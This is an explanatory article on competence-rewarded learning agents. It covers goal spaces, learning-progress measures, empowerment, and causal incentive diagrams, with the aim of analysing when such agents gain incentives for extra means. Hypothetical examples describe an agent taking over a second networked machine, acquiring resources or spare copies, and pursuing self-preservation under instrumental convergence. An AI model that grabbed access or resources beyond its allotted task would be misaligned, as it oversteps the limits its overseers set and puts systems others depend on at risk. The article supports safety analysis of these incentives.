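# Limited Goals and Unlimited Means in Agents Rewarded for Competence

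## What is an agent that is rewarded for competence?

Competence-driven agents are learning programs or robots rewarded for how well they reach goals, or for how quickly they improve at reaching them. Researchers in robotics and machine learning began building them so that a machine could keep acquiring skills without an engineer writing a new reward for each one. The same idea is now used to train agents built on language models. Designers usually decide in advance which goals such an agent can pursue, but this may not limit what the agent would benefit from having, such as more resources, more computing power, or a spare copy of something it relies on. Whether it does depends on exactly what the reward measures.

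### Reward, policy and goal

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal, called the reward. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The agent's action space is the set of elementary moves available to it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) write that sum with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

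A plain reinforcement learner has one reward function and therefore one task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives a description of the goal as well as the state, and the reward also depends on the goal. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) treats a goal as a parameter of the reward function and a skill as the policy for one goal. A goal is often a state to reach, but it can be any constraint on behaviour, such as finishing within a certain number of steps. The agent's goal space is the set of all goals it may be given or may set itself.

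The reward in such a setup can be very strict. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent in Craftax, a simulated survival game, that uses a single policy for all goals and receives the current goal as encoded text. The reward is 1 at the moment the agent achieves that goal and 0 at all other times. The agent earns nothing for partial progress or for completing other goals, so its other actions count only through their effect on the current goal.

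### Reward from outside and reward from within

In many applications, the reward measures success at an outside task, such as scoring points in a game or delivering parcels. Psychologists use the term intrinsic motivation for doing something for its own sake. It is easy to confuse with motivation that merely arises inside the agent. Oudeyer and Kaplan use a child's homework to separate the two in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* A child who works to avoid punishment has an external reason. A child who works because she dreams of a certain job has a reason of her own, but the homework is still a means to something else. Only a child who enjoys the problems is intrinsically motivated.

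For machines, Oudeyer and Kaplan propose a more exact criterion, taken from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A reward is intrinsic if it comes from comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of what the information is about. This includes a reward for finding surprises but not one for finding food or water. An intrinsic reward for competence therefore does not depend on the content of the goals. Moving a hand to a point and growing a plant in a game bring the same reward if the agent's pattern of success at them is the same. The particular things the agent ends up pursuing come from the goal space.

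*What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (2007) sorts the possible rewards into classes, and the most important division is between knowledge-based and competence-based rewards. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent predicted with what it then observed. The simplest version rewards large errors, so the agent seeks novelty. Its known weakness is that a robot can keep earning reward by watching a leaf move in the wind, because the movement never becomes predictable. A better version rewards a decrease in errors. Competence-based rewards compare a goal with what the agent brought about. The two kinds of reward can differ because an agent may perfectly predict something it has no power to change.

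Oudeyer and Kaplan class empowerment as a knowledge-based measure. It is, roughly, how much an agent's actions can affect what its sensors later detect. An agent rewarded for empowerment is rewarded for control itself, whereas a competence-driven agent is rewarded for reaching goals, and control is useful to it only as far as it helps reach them.

The idea that competence is a motive is older than any of these machines. In the 1950s, some psychologists explained exploration as a drive like hunger, which arises from a deficit and stops when the deficit is gone. The American psychologist Robert White objected in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959) that curiosity does not work this way. He defined competence as "an organism's capacity to interact effectively with its environment", as quoted in *Analysis of the Literature Reviews of the Concept of Competence* (2020). In a passage reproduced by CYC-Net,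 a site for people who work with children, he described how a small child practises grasping and letting go of objects. He argued that this practice is selective and persistent, and that it cannot be serving hunger or any other primary drive because the skill is of no use to those drives until it is nearly perfect.

Psychologists have since used "competence" to mean several things. Lintunen and colleagues distinguish four: seeing that one's action has an effect, using a skill, performing well at an intended task, and growing in ability. A competence-driven agent's reward tracks performance or growth. Which one it tracks makes some difference, because an agent that has mastered all its goals still performs well but has stopped growing.

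### One turn of the goal exploration loop

*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) illustrates the mechanism with a simple simulated robot arm, which has 15 joints and a total length of 50 units. Its action space consists of small changes in the joint angles, and its goal space consists of hand positions on a flat rectangle of 150 by 300 units. The arm can reach less than a ninth of that rectangle, and the program does not specify which part. Many postures put the hand in the same place, so practising movements at random keeps producing the same few results. Baranes and Oudeyer compare this to learning ten ways of pushing a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions.

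The program starts each turn of the loop by choosing a goal. It divides the rectangle into regions, splits them further as it gathers experience, and records recent scores in each. About 70% of the time, it picks a region, with more weight on those that are currently more interesting, and takes a random point inside it. About 20% of the time, it takes a random point from anywhere in the rectangle. The rest of the time, it goes to an interesting region and tries again near the goal that scored worst there.

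The arm then tries to reach the goal. It starts from a slightly bent rest position and moves the hand in small steps along a straight line towards the goal. The program calculates each joint change from the arm's earlier movements in similar postures. If the hand's movement differs too much from the program's prediction, the arm makes 20 small random movements on the spot to collect better data. The attempt ends when the hand reaches the goal or has travelled one and a half times the distance it had to cover.

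The competence measure is the rule that turns an attempt into a score. Here it is the distance left to the goal divided by the starting distance, so closing half the gap earns the same score whether the goal is near or far. A hand that finishes farther from the goal than it started gets the lowest score.

The program's skill improves throughout an attempt because it records how each small movement affects the hand and uses those records in its next calculation. When the hand misses the target and ends at another point, the program records that point as a goal it has reached.

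Finally, the new score changes the interest of its region, and the program chooses again. Interest means learning progress, which is the change in measured competence over a recent window of attempts. Baranes and Oudeyer count a fall in competence as well as a rise, because a fall may come from a change in the surroundings or the body, such as a broken part, and the old skill then needs practice again. Where scores hold steady, whether good or bad, interest drops towards zero.

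In a run of 30,000 small movements, the program first chose goals clustered around the arm's rest position. Then, for a while, most of its goals were in places the arm cannot reach, because average scores were falling there and the program counts a fall as progress. After that, it spent most of its time inside the reachable half-circle and moved on from places where its competence had become high and stable. In a longer test of 200,000 movements, the 15-joint arm reached new positions significantly more accurately with this method than with random goals or random joint movements.

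The method worked with a goal space up to about 100 times the size of the reachable area, but beyond that random movement did better. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a human still had to set at least rough bounds on the goals. Their reason was efficient practice, not safety.

Researchers tend to call two different signals in the loop reward. One measures success at the current goal and shapes the movements. The other, learning progress, shapes the choice of the next goal. In the arm program, learning progress only sets the odds of choosing a region, and the program never works out which choice now would bring more progress later. In the scheme that Oudeyer and Kaplan outlined, the agent selects goals to maximise the expected sum of such rewards over the future. That agent could have a reason to prepare for later success, whereas the arm program could not act on such a reason even if one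 existed.

### The same loop with a language model inside

The experiment with the arm is old, but researchers still use the loop, often with a language model inside it to carry out the goals, propose them, or estimate which ones are worth practising. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with 248 million parameters in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent walks to objects, picks them up and combines them to grow plants and animals. The agent has eight actions. A goal is a written instruction paired with a starting scene, which gives about 20 million combinations, most of them impossible to achieve. The researchers sampled training sets from these in which 80% of the goals were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

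An agent with so many goals cannot keep retesting itself on each one to find out where it is improving. Gaven and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the same language model to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal. The difference between its current prediction and an earlier copy's is the estimated learning progress. The agent picks goals in proportion to this estimate, with some random choices. After 500,000 attempts at a set of 25,000 goals, it succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category. The only other method in the comparison to manage this needed human experts to sort the goals into groups beforehand, though it learned faster. The researchers advise against generalising from small models in a controlled game to open-ended learning in the real world.

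In other recent systems, such as *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both proposes tasks and solves them. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines an implementation that uses coding problems. An environment checks each proposed problem, and the model earns reward for correct solutions and for proposing problems that are challenging but still learnable. The reward for proposals is closer to a preference for the right difficulty than to a reward for learning progress. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) distinguishes between choosing goals by how hard a task is now and choosing them by how fast performance on it is changing.

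The goals an agent writes for itself are still limited. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), whose agent generates its own tasks in plain language, notes that the agent's implementation and its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under) always constrain its goals, however vague those instructions are. These limits may differ from the ones a person would choose. Some designers ask a language model to pick interesting goals, assuming it has absorbed a human sense of what is interesting, but *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a direct comparison in which models chose goals differently from people.

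### Goals that serve other goals

In Little-Zoo, the agent earns a reward for picking up an object only when picking it up is the current goal. An agent may still pursue things that aren't part of its reward, called instrumental goals, because they help it reach another goal. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child who loves tennis and dislikes cycling, but will cycle to get to the court.

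In his instrumental convergence thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that certain instrumental goals make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals even if their final goals have little in common. His examples include self-preservation, improving one's own reasoning and acquiring resources.

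The robot arm cannot illustrate the thesis, because its simulated world contains only a hand, some joints and an empty plane. An agent in Little-Zoo already has a few instrumental goals. To grow a lion it first needs plants, and to grow plants it needs water, so it has a use for water even though its instruction is about a lion. These goals stay within the game, because the agent's eight text commands affect nothing outside it. An agent's reach is everything it can bring about with its actions, given its surroundings and its skill. If an agent had the same instructions and a command line on a networked computer, its reach would extend to files, accounts and other machines that no one had in mind when writing the list of goals.

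## How does limiting an agent's goals differ from limiting its actions?

A designer can restrict an agent's goals or what its actions can affect, and these restrictions apply to different parts of the system.

### Goals, actions and the world between them

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning agents using a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function T. The transition function represents the world by giving the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. A separate goal space, G, specifies what the agent should try to do. Each goal in G has an encoding, which describes the goal to the policy, and an achievement function, which measures how well a state satisfies the goal.

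Goals enter the model only through the reward, so removing a goal from G does not change S, A or T. An agent with one goal can take the same actions, with the same effects, as it could with a million. Removing an action from A leaves the reward for each goal unchanged but may prevent the agent from reaching some states.

Limiting an agent's goals determines which end states earn reward, while limiting its actions determines which states it can pass through on the way. Suppose an agent's only goal is for a particular file to contain the correct total of a year's sales by noon. It could add up the figures on its own machine, copy the total from a colleague's folder over the network, or take over a second machine to finish sooner. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the usual scoring rule for agents built on language models as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, all three routes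 earn 1, so the goal limit does not distinguish between them. If the designer disconnects the machine from the network, only the first route remains, whatever the goal is.

A designer can also specify in the goal how the agent may reach it, for example by adding "without using another machine". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, class goals with such conditions as more complex than goals without them. By 2020, research on agents that choose their own goals had made little use of such conditions. Colas and colleagues note that all the reinforcement learning methods in their survey judged success from a single state, so even "jump twice" would need an extra feature to track the past. Conditions on how an agent reaches a goal also cover only the methods that the designer thought of.

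### Why the list of actions is not the limit

The agent's reach depends on A and T together. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) make this idea precise in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. From a given starting state, each policy produces a distribution over the states the agent will occupy later. The set of these distributions for all possible policies contains everything the agent could bring about with perfect skill.

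Ji and colleagues then distinguish two measures of control. Potential empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's choices could carry about its future state. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states, so 1,024 reachable states give 10 bits. Effective empowerment is the amount of information the agent's choices carry under its current policy. A hiker on a mountain peak with many trails has high potential empowerment even if she knows the way down only one of them. The everyday sense of reach is closer to effective empowerment, because both depend on current skill. Practice can raise effective empowerment at most to the potential level, and a designer who tests an unskilled agent may see very little of that potential.

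Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, used a simulated arm whose reach grows in this way. The arm has seven joints, and each movement is specified by 21 numbers. Very few random choices of those numbers make the arm touch the ball in front of it, so at first it can hardly move the ball anywhere. With practice it can move the ball to more places within a disc of radius 1, which is the limit of its reach, although its action space never changes. As in Baranes and Oudeyer's experiment, some goals stay out of reach, because goals are chosen from a square that encloses the disc, and about 21% of the square lies outside it.

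Agents can also combine skills. *HERAKLES* (2025) trains a high-level and a low-level policy together because, as a goal space expands, the agent meets goals that require several actions in combination. Eight actions over ten steps give about 1.07 billion possible sequences, although many end in the same state. A designer would learn little about where those sequences lead from reading the list of eight actions.

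The surroundings matter at least as much as skill. A set of keystrokes that changes one file on an isolated machine can move money on a machine that is logged in to a payment system. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) contains a small constructed world that isolates this effect. A person stands in a hub with several rooms, which are the possible goals, and a board of switches. The person can give commands to enter a room, flip a switch or wait, and a robot's behaviour determines which commands work. With 15 switches, three rooms and ten steps, the paper's formulas give these results:

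- If only the switch commands work, the person controls 40 bits' worth of outcomes and cannot reach any of the three goals.
- If only the room commands work, the person controls just under 5 bits' worth and can reach any of the three.

The list of commands is the same in both cases. The example also shows that the number of outcomes an agent controls is a poor guide to how useful its reach is for a given set of goals. Ji and colleagues prove a related result for worlds with a finite number of states. High potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward if the reward is equally likely to favour any direction. If some rewards are likelier than others, the guarantee fails, and a state with high empowerment may not help. A fixed list of goals is about as lopsided as a set of rewards can be. Wider reach helps an agent with such a list only if some of the added outcomes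 bear on the listed goals.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turn the same dependence into a rough scale from 0 to 5, which they call efficacy. It combines how much control the agent has with how consequential its environment is. An agent with only a minor impact on its environment scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 if it acts on physical objects directly. They offer these scores as heuristics, and some systems fit the categories badly. A program that places its own orders on a stock market handles no physical objects, but it also doesn't need people to carry out its decisions. This doesn't undermine their main point, which is that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and tools.

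### Four combinations of goals and reach

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the complexity of an agent's goals separately from its efficacy. The number of goals an agent has is also separate from its reach, as the four cases below illustrate. An agent has wide reach here if its actions can change things that people outside the task depend on. Having many available moves does not by itself give an agent wide reach. The game of Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe, but all of them take place on the board.

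| | Small reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Few goals** | AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Its one goal is to win the game, and its moves change only the position on the board. | A trading agent. Its one goal is to increase the value of a portfolio, and its orders move real money and can affect prices for other traders. |
| **Many goals** | A player in simulated game worlds. Its goals are combinations of conditions such as being near, holding or seeing an object, and its moves change only the simulation. | A language model that operates a computer. Its goals are whatever tasks users type in, and its clicks can change anything that the computer's accounts can change. |

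The simulated player comes from work by Stooke and colleagues. As Colas and colleagues describe it, engineers defined a very large but bounded set of goals by hand. The player can affect little because it acts only within the simulation, and cutting its list of goals to one would not reduce what it can affect.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out transactions worth millions of dollars. Both could have the same goal and run on the same model. Connecting the first adviser to a brokerage account moves it from the left of the table towards the right and requires no edit to its goals. Even without the account, the adviser has some reach, since its recommendations affect the market whenever a client follows them.

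### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Whether an agent has a reason to affect something is a separate question from whether that thing is within its reach. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to answer the first question. These graphs have one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward (which the paper calls utility), and others for the remaining features of the situation. An arrow from one node to another means that the first causally influences the second. An arrow into the decision means that the agent observes that feature before it chooses.

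In the sales example, let D be the agent's decision, X the number of machines working on the total, and U the reward. The agent's decision affects how many machines it has, which affects whether the file is ready by noon, so the diagram contains the path D → X → U. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on X only if a path runs from D through X to U.

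Under their definition, the agent has an incentive to control X if the expected reward would change when X changed as though the agent had decided differently, while every other effect of the decision stayed the same. Suppose the best policy is to take over the second machine, and the file is then ready on time with probability 0.95. With only one machine and nothing else changed, the probability is 0.80, so the agent has an incentive to control X. If one machine always finished on time, both values would be 1 and there would be no incentive, even though the arrows are the same. The path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether there is one depends on the probabilities.

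The agent has an incentive to change the number of machines (X) only if there is a path from its decision (D) to X and from X to its reward (U). An action limit breaks the path from D to X. A goal limit changes the reward but not what the decision affects, so it can break only the path from X to U, and it does so only if X makes no difference to any remaining goal. A second machine that helps with sales totals probably also helps with tax returns and weather forecasts, so deleting the tax and weather goals leaves the path through sales totals intact.

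An action limit does not stop the agent from benefiting if X changes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to bring it about. An earlier definition of incentives, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), required only a path from X to the reward, so it counted the resignation. Carey and colleagues objected that this overstates the incentives that shape what an agent does. Everitt and colleagues kept the older idea under the name "value of control" and added the stricter one.

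The difference between value of control and a control incentive matters for an agent that can gain new ways to act. Under an action limit, the second machine may have value of control without any control incentive. If somebody later connects the agent to the network, or the agent learns to persuade a colleague to start the machine, the first half of the path appears and so does the incentive, even though the agent's goals have not changed. How well real action limits prevent this is an empirical question.

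Changing an agent's objective can remove its incentive to use certain means without reducing the number of goals it has. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the program has an incentive to change those opinions. In their redesign, the reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases the reward, but the program still has a reason to choose posts the user would like. The fix depends on accurate predictions. If the model is trained on data from users whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, that influence affects the reward again.

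These diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and they assume the designer knows all the relevant causal links. A missing arrow from D through a helpful colleague to X would make an action limit look complete when it isn't. The mathematics covers a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one, and it doesn't work well when causal links change over time. The definition also leaves out side effects. An agent with no incentive to control X may still damage it while pursuing its goal, so breaking the second half of the path does not protect X from accidents.

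### When the agent learns its own goal space

So far the goals have been a fixed list. Colas and colleagues report that most of the methods they surveyed also used a bounded set of goals defined by engineers. Some agents learn the goal encodings themselves, which makes it less clear what a fixed goal space is.

In the experiment with the arm and ball, Péré and colleagues first showed a learning program 70-by-70-pixel images of the ball in random places. The program learned to compress each image into a short list of either two or ten numbers. The researchers then froze the encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, and the arm began to practise with goals chosen from the compressed descriptions. With some of these learned goal spaces, the arm explored as well as it did with a hand-designed one. The learned goal space is fixed, but no person wrote out what it contains. The program measures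 success as the distance between the encoded result and the encoded goal, so any scene the encoder places close to the goal counts as a success, even if it is unlike anything in the training images.

Freezing the encoder also limits what the agent can discover, so Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019) kept retraining theirs in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*. Their program explores Lenia, a simulated grid where patterns grow and move according to local rules. It picks a goal, finds the past experiment whose result was most similar, and runs a slightly altered version of that experiment. At regular intervals, it retrains the encoder on the patterns it has found, drawing half of the training examples from the most recent batch. It then recalculates the description of every earlier result. The program found about as wide a variety of patterns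 as a version whose encoder was trained beforehand on patterns that human experts had collected.

Reinke and colleagues' program always draws its goals from the same range of numbers, but the meaning of those numbers changes with each retraining. Fixing a goal space therefore requires keeping the encoder and the achievement function the same, as well as the range of encodings. Language can also loosen the limit. Colas and colleagues describe an agent, IMAGINE, that combines words from goals it already knows into goals it has never encountered. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* gives "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment" as an example of a standing instruction. That wording could stay the same for years while the activities that count as following it multiplied.

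If an agent learns its goals from what it has already brought about, its goal space grows as it becomes able to do more. In Lenia, this can only add more patterns on a grid. On a networked computer, the agent's goals could come to involve each new account or machine it gained access to, so the limit on its goals would depend on the limit on its actions.

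## When does a competence reward stop paying on a fixed set of goals?

In the sales example, a second machine is no use to an agent that always finishes on time with one. The reward has saturated, meaning further improvement no longer raises it noticeably. If the reward also depended on how early the total was ready, the second machine could still help. The goal is the same in both cases, so when the reward saturates depends on the competence measure. It also depends on whether the agent uses the measure to choose goals or to train skills.

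### Scores for a single attempt

The simplest measure is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its average over many attempts is the success rate, p, and an agent that never fails cannot raise it further.

A distance measure gives credit for near misses. Baranes and Oudeyer define a general version as C = −d², where d is the distance between the goal and the place where the attempt ended. They also give any result within a set tolerance the maximum score of 0. If the tolerance is 1 cm, an error of 3 cm scores −9 and an error of 2 cm scores −4, but errors of 0.9 cm and 0.1 cm both score 0. The tolerance therefore determines where the measure saturates. Lintunen and colleagues describe a system called RIG whose reward has no such cut-off. The reward is the negative distance between compressed descriptions of the current scene and the goal scene, so extra precision raises the reward until the descriptions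 match exactly.

Discounted success rewards speed as well as success. If the agent receives 1 on reaching the goal after T steps, and nothing otherwise, that reward is worth γ^T at the start of the attempt. With γ at 0.99, a success after 100 steps is worth 0.37, after 50 steps 0.61, after ten steps 0.90 and after five steps 0.95. The plain success score is 1 in all four cases. Discounted success saturates later than plain success, when the agent finishes in the fewest steps the task allows. The gains shrink before that point. Going from 100 steps to 50 adds 0.24, while going from ten to five adds 0.05.

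A penalty for each step has a similar effect. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to reach points in space, push a cube, lift a cube to a chosen point and stack one cube on another. At each step the reward is 0 if the scene meets the current goal and −1 if it does not. Ignoring discounting, an arm that reaches the goal in 20 steps and stays there gets a total of −20, and one that needs only ten gets −10. Each step saved adds 1 to the total, however many the arm has already saved.

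A designer can also subtract effort, for example with C = success − λ × effort, where λ is the price of a unit of effort. If λ is 0.1 and the agent always succeeds, cutting its effort from three units to one raises its score from 0.7 to 0.9. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, add a bonus for low effort instead. Their example is a wheeled robot that pushes a ball, with the reward

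R = α·e^(−m²) + β·w + (1 − α − β)·e^(−E²)

Here m is the difference between the ball's movement and the movement the robot aimed for, w is the closest the robot came to a wall, and E is the energy it used. The weights α and β are part of the goal. If α is 0.5 and β is 0, accuracy and energy count equally. A perfect push that uses one unit of energy then earns 0.68, and one that uses half a unit earns 0.89. A robot that has perfected the push can therefore still have almost a third of the reward left to gain by using less energy. But the formula covers only the effort that the designer measures. Forestier and colleagues calculate energy from speeds, so work done for the robot by another machine would add nothing to E.

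### Scores across many conditions

A score also depends on where the agent starts. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, study a robot arm that learns to cast a fishing line to chosen places on the water, and they define its performance as an average over goals and starting situations. Applied to success rates, the average for one goal is

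C = Σ P(c)·p(c)

where P(c) is how often condition c occurs and p(c) is the success rate in that condition.

Suppose a robot makes 90% of its attempts in ordinary conditions, where it succeeds 99% of the time, and the rest in unusual conditions, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Its average success rate is 92%. If it raised the 30% to 90%, its average would be 98%. A robot that tested itself only in ordinary conditions would record 99% both before and after that improvement, so it would already seem to have little reward left to gain. If the designer later added slippery floors or poor light to the conditions, the robot could improve again, even though its list of goals had not changed.

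An agent usually does not know all the conditions under which people will judge it. In the framework of Forestier and colleagues, the experimenter tests the robot on problems and starting situations that the robot does not know while it is learning. The survey by Colas and colleagues lists a similar test, which measures the success rate on goals that the experimenter kept out of training. Researchers use both tests to evaluate an agent, but the agent has to estimate its competence from its own attempts.

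### Learning progress and how agents use it

The arm in *CURIOUS* spends about a tenth of its attempts testing itself. In these tests it leaves out the random variation that it adds when exploring, and it records a 1 or a 0 for each result. Its competence at one kind of goal, C(n), is the average of its last l results. Learning progress is the difference between that average and the one before it:

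LP(n) = C(n) − C(n − l)

If the arm succeeded in 50 of its first 100 tests and 80 of the next 100, its learning progress would be 0.30. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes another way to estimate learning progress, which is to fit a straight line through recent rewards and take its slope. Baranes and Oudeyer split one window of attempts into two halves and divide the difference between the two halves' totals by the length of the whole window. This gives 0.15 in the same example, but halving every figure doesn't change which goals show the most progress.

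The arm chooses goals by the absolute value, |LP|, so a fall counts as much as a rise. The probability of choosing goals of kind i is

P(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε)·|LPᵢ| / Σ|LPⱼ|

where N is the number of kinds of goal and ε is the share of choices that the arm makes at random. Take four kinds of goal and an ε of 0.2. If learning progress is 0.30 on the first kind, 0.10 on the second and zero on the others, the shares of practice are 65%, 25%, 5% and 5%. If learning progress is 0.01 on the first kind and zero on the rest, the first kind gets 85%. Only the ratios matter, so an agent with almost nothing left to learn practises as much as it ever did. If every value is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and the designer has to supply another rule, such as choosing at random.

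Some designs also discount progress according to how the agent learns. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, gave a simulated arm seven strategies for learning to throw a ball or place it at a chosen angle. It could practise alone, copy the movements of any of three simulated teachers, or try to match any teacher's results in its own way. The program divided the average progress from each strategy by a penalty, set at 2 for strategies involving a teacher and 1 for practising alone. Progress of 0.30 with a teacher therefore counted as 0.15, less than progress of 0.20 alone. The two values were arbitrary, but such a penalty could represent time, energy or a teacher's willingness to help. As the arm learned more, it increasingly practised alone.

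Dividing by a cost and subtracting it have different effects near saturation. If a strategy brings no progress, its score after division is zero whatever it costs, so the score no longer favours low-cost strategies. If the program subtracted the cost instead, useless strategies would score below zero, and the lowest-cost one would still score highest among them, even after learning had stopped.

### Why halving the failures may earn almost nothing

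Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and much later from 0.98 to 0.99. The first improvement gives learning progress of 0.30 and the second gives 0.01, which is 30 times smaller. But the two reduce failures by similar factors. The first cuts them from 500 to 200 in every 1,000 attempts, a factor of 2.5, and the second cuts them from 20 to 10, a factor of 2. The second improvement could matter just as much to people who depend on the agent, especially if each failure is serious.

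A designer who wanted the reward to reflect this could measure competence on a logarithmic scale of failures:

L = −log₂(1 − p)

This score rises by 1 each time the failure rate halves. The first improvement adds 1.32 and the second adds 1.00. Raising the success rate from 0.99 to 0.995 adds another 1.00, and so does raising it from 0.995 to 0.9975. The reward keeps growing as long as the agent can keep halving its failure rate.

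In practice, the agent reaches the limits of measurement first. With 100 tests in each window, chance typically shifts the difference between two windows by about 0.017 at these success rates, which can easily hide an improvement of 0.01. The agent would need roughly 1,200 tests in each window to make that improvement twice as large as the typical chance variation, compared with about 18 for the rise from 0.50 to 0.80. If a window contains no failures, L is infinite, so the designer has to cap it.

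Taking the absolute value keeps the noise from averaging out to zero. With windows of 100 tests, an agent whose true success rate stays at 0.99 will by chance record an average |LP| of about 0.01, which is about as large as the real improvement from 0.98 to 0.99.

The table shows what each measure still rewards once an agent succeeds at its goals under ordinary conditions.

| Measure | Formula | What still pays |
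|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1 or 0 | Nothing |
| Distance with a tolerance | −d², or 0 within the tolerance | Nothing |
| Distance without a tolerance | −d² | Greater precision, up to an exact match |
| Discounted success | γ^T | Finishing sooner, down to the fewest steps possible |
| Success minus effort | 1 − λ × effort | Using less of whatever effort the designer measures |
| Success across conditions | Σ P(c)·p(c) | Succeeding in unusual conditions |
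| Failures on a logarithmic scale | −log₂(1 − p) | Each further halving of the failure rate |
| Learning progress | C now − C before | Any further rise in C |

Learning progress has no fixed saturation point, because it depends on the competence measure C. Moerland and colleagues note that a familiar state stays interesting to a competence-driven agent while the agent is still getting better or faster at reaching it. A robot that has stopped failing can therefore still make learning progress if C includes speed. When C stops rising on easy goals, an agent rewarded for learning progress moves on to harder ones, as Nguyen and Oudeyer describe for the fishing robot. In a fixed set of goals, the harder ones eventually run out.

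Learning progress is zero when an agent has mastered a goal, but also when its score stays low. Lintunen and colleagues mention systems that select tasks by the gap between the agent's current performance and an estimate of the best possible agent's performance. If an agent is stuck at a success rate of 0.6 when 0.9 is possible, its learning progress is zero but the gap is 0.3.

### Choosing goals and training skills

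In most designs, an agent built around learning progress still has a use for speed and reliability after its progress reaches zero, because the choice of goals is separate from the training of skills. Baranes and Oudeyer's arm program separates the two, as does the general algorithm in the survey by Colas and colleagues.

In *CURIOUS*, the program uses learning progress to choose its next goal and which stored experience to learn from. The reward that trains the arm's movements is still 0 or −1 at each step. Suppose the arm now stacks the cubes on every attempt, taking 20 steps. Every test is a success, so learning progress is zero. Training still favours any movement that stacks them in 10 steps, because the total reward would be −10 instead of −20. With learning progress at zero, the program may choose stacking only at random, which happened 5% of the time for each kind of goal in the example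 above. The arm would take longer to discover the faster movement, but the reward for it would be the same.

An incentive for extra means can persist in the same way. Extra means are resources, computing power, access or spare copies beyond what the designer gave the agent for its goals. If they would make the agent faster or more reliable, the reward that trains the skill can favour them long after learning progress has fallen to zero. The incentive can also remain after training ends. The designer no longer needs learning progress once the agent is put to work, but the agent's policy still reflects whatever the skill reward favoured.

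The reward that trains the skill can also saturate. If it is a plain success score with no discounting, an agent that never fails has nothing more to gain from either signal. Baranes and Oudeyer's 15-joint arm comes close to this. Its score gave no credit for speed, so once the hand reliably reached its goals, getting there faster could not improve the score.

Lintunen and colleagues describe an older design in which the agent's behaviour depends more directly on the fading reward. The agent is rewarded for bringing about certain events, such as turning on a light. The reward is 1 − P, where P is roughly how strongly the agent expected its skill to produce the event at the next step. The reward is largest when the event is a complete surprise and falls to zero when the agent is certain of it. P is lower if the agent expected to need several more steps, so the agent still gets some reward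 for producing the event early. Once the agent can predict the event perfectly, this reward gives it no reason to cause the event again.

### An agent that plans for its total future progress

The situation is different for an agent that plans ahead to collect as much learning progress as possible, as in the scheme Oudeyer and Kaplan outlined. Forestier and colleagues also describe goal selection as a way "to maximize future intrinsic rewards". But their robot's program does not plan ahead either. It keeps a running average of recent progress in each group of goals and tends to choose the groups with higher averages.

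An agent that did plan in this way could earn only a limited total reward from a fixed set of goals. Suppose its competence at a goal rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.9. The two gains, 0.3 and 0.4, add up to 0.7, which is the final competence minus the starting competence, because the steps in between cancel out. If competence cannot exceed 1, a goal that starts at 0.2 can yield at most 0.8 in total, and 100 such goals can yield at most 80.

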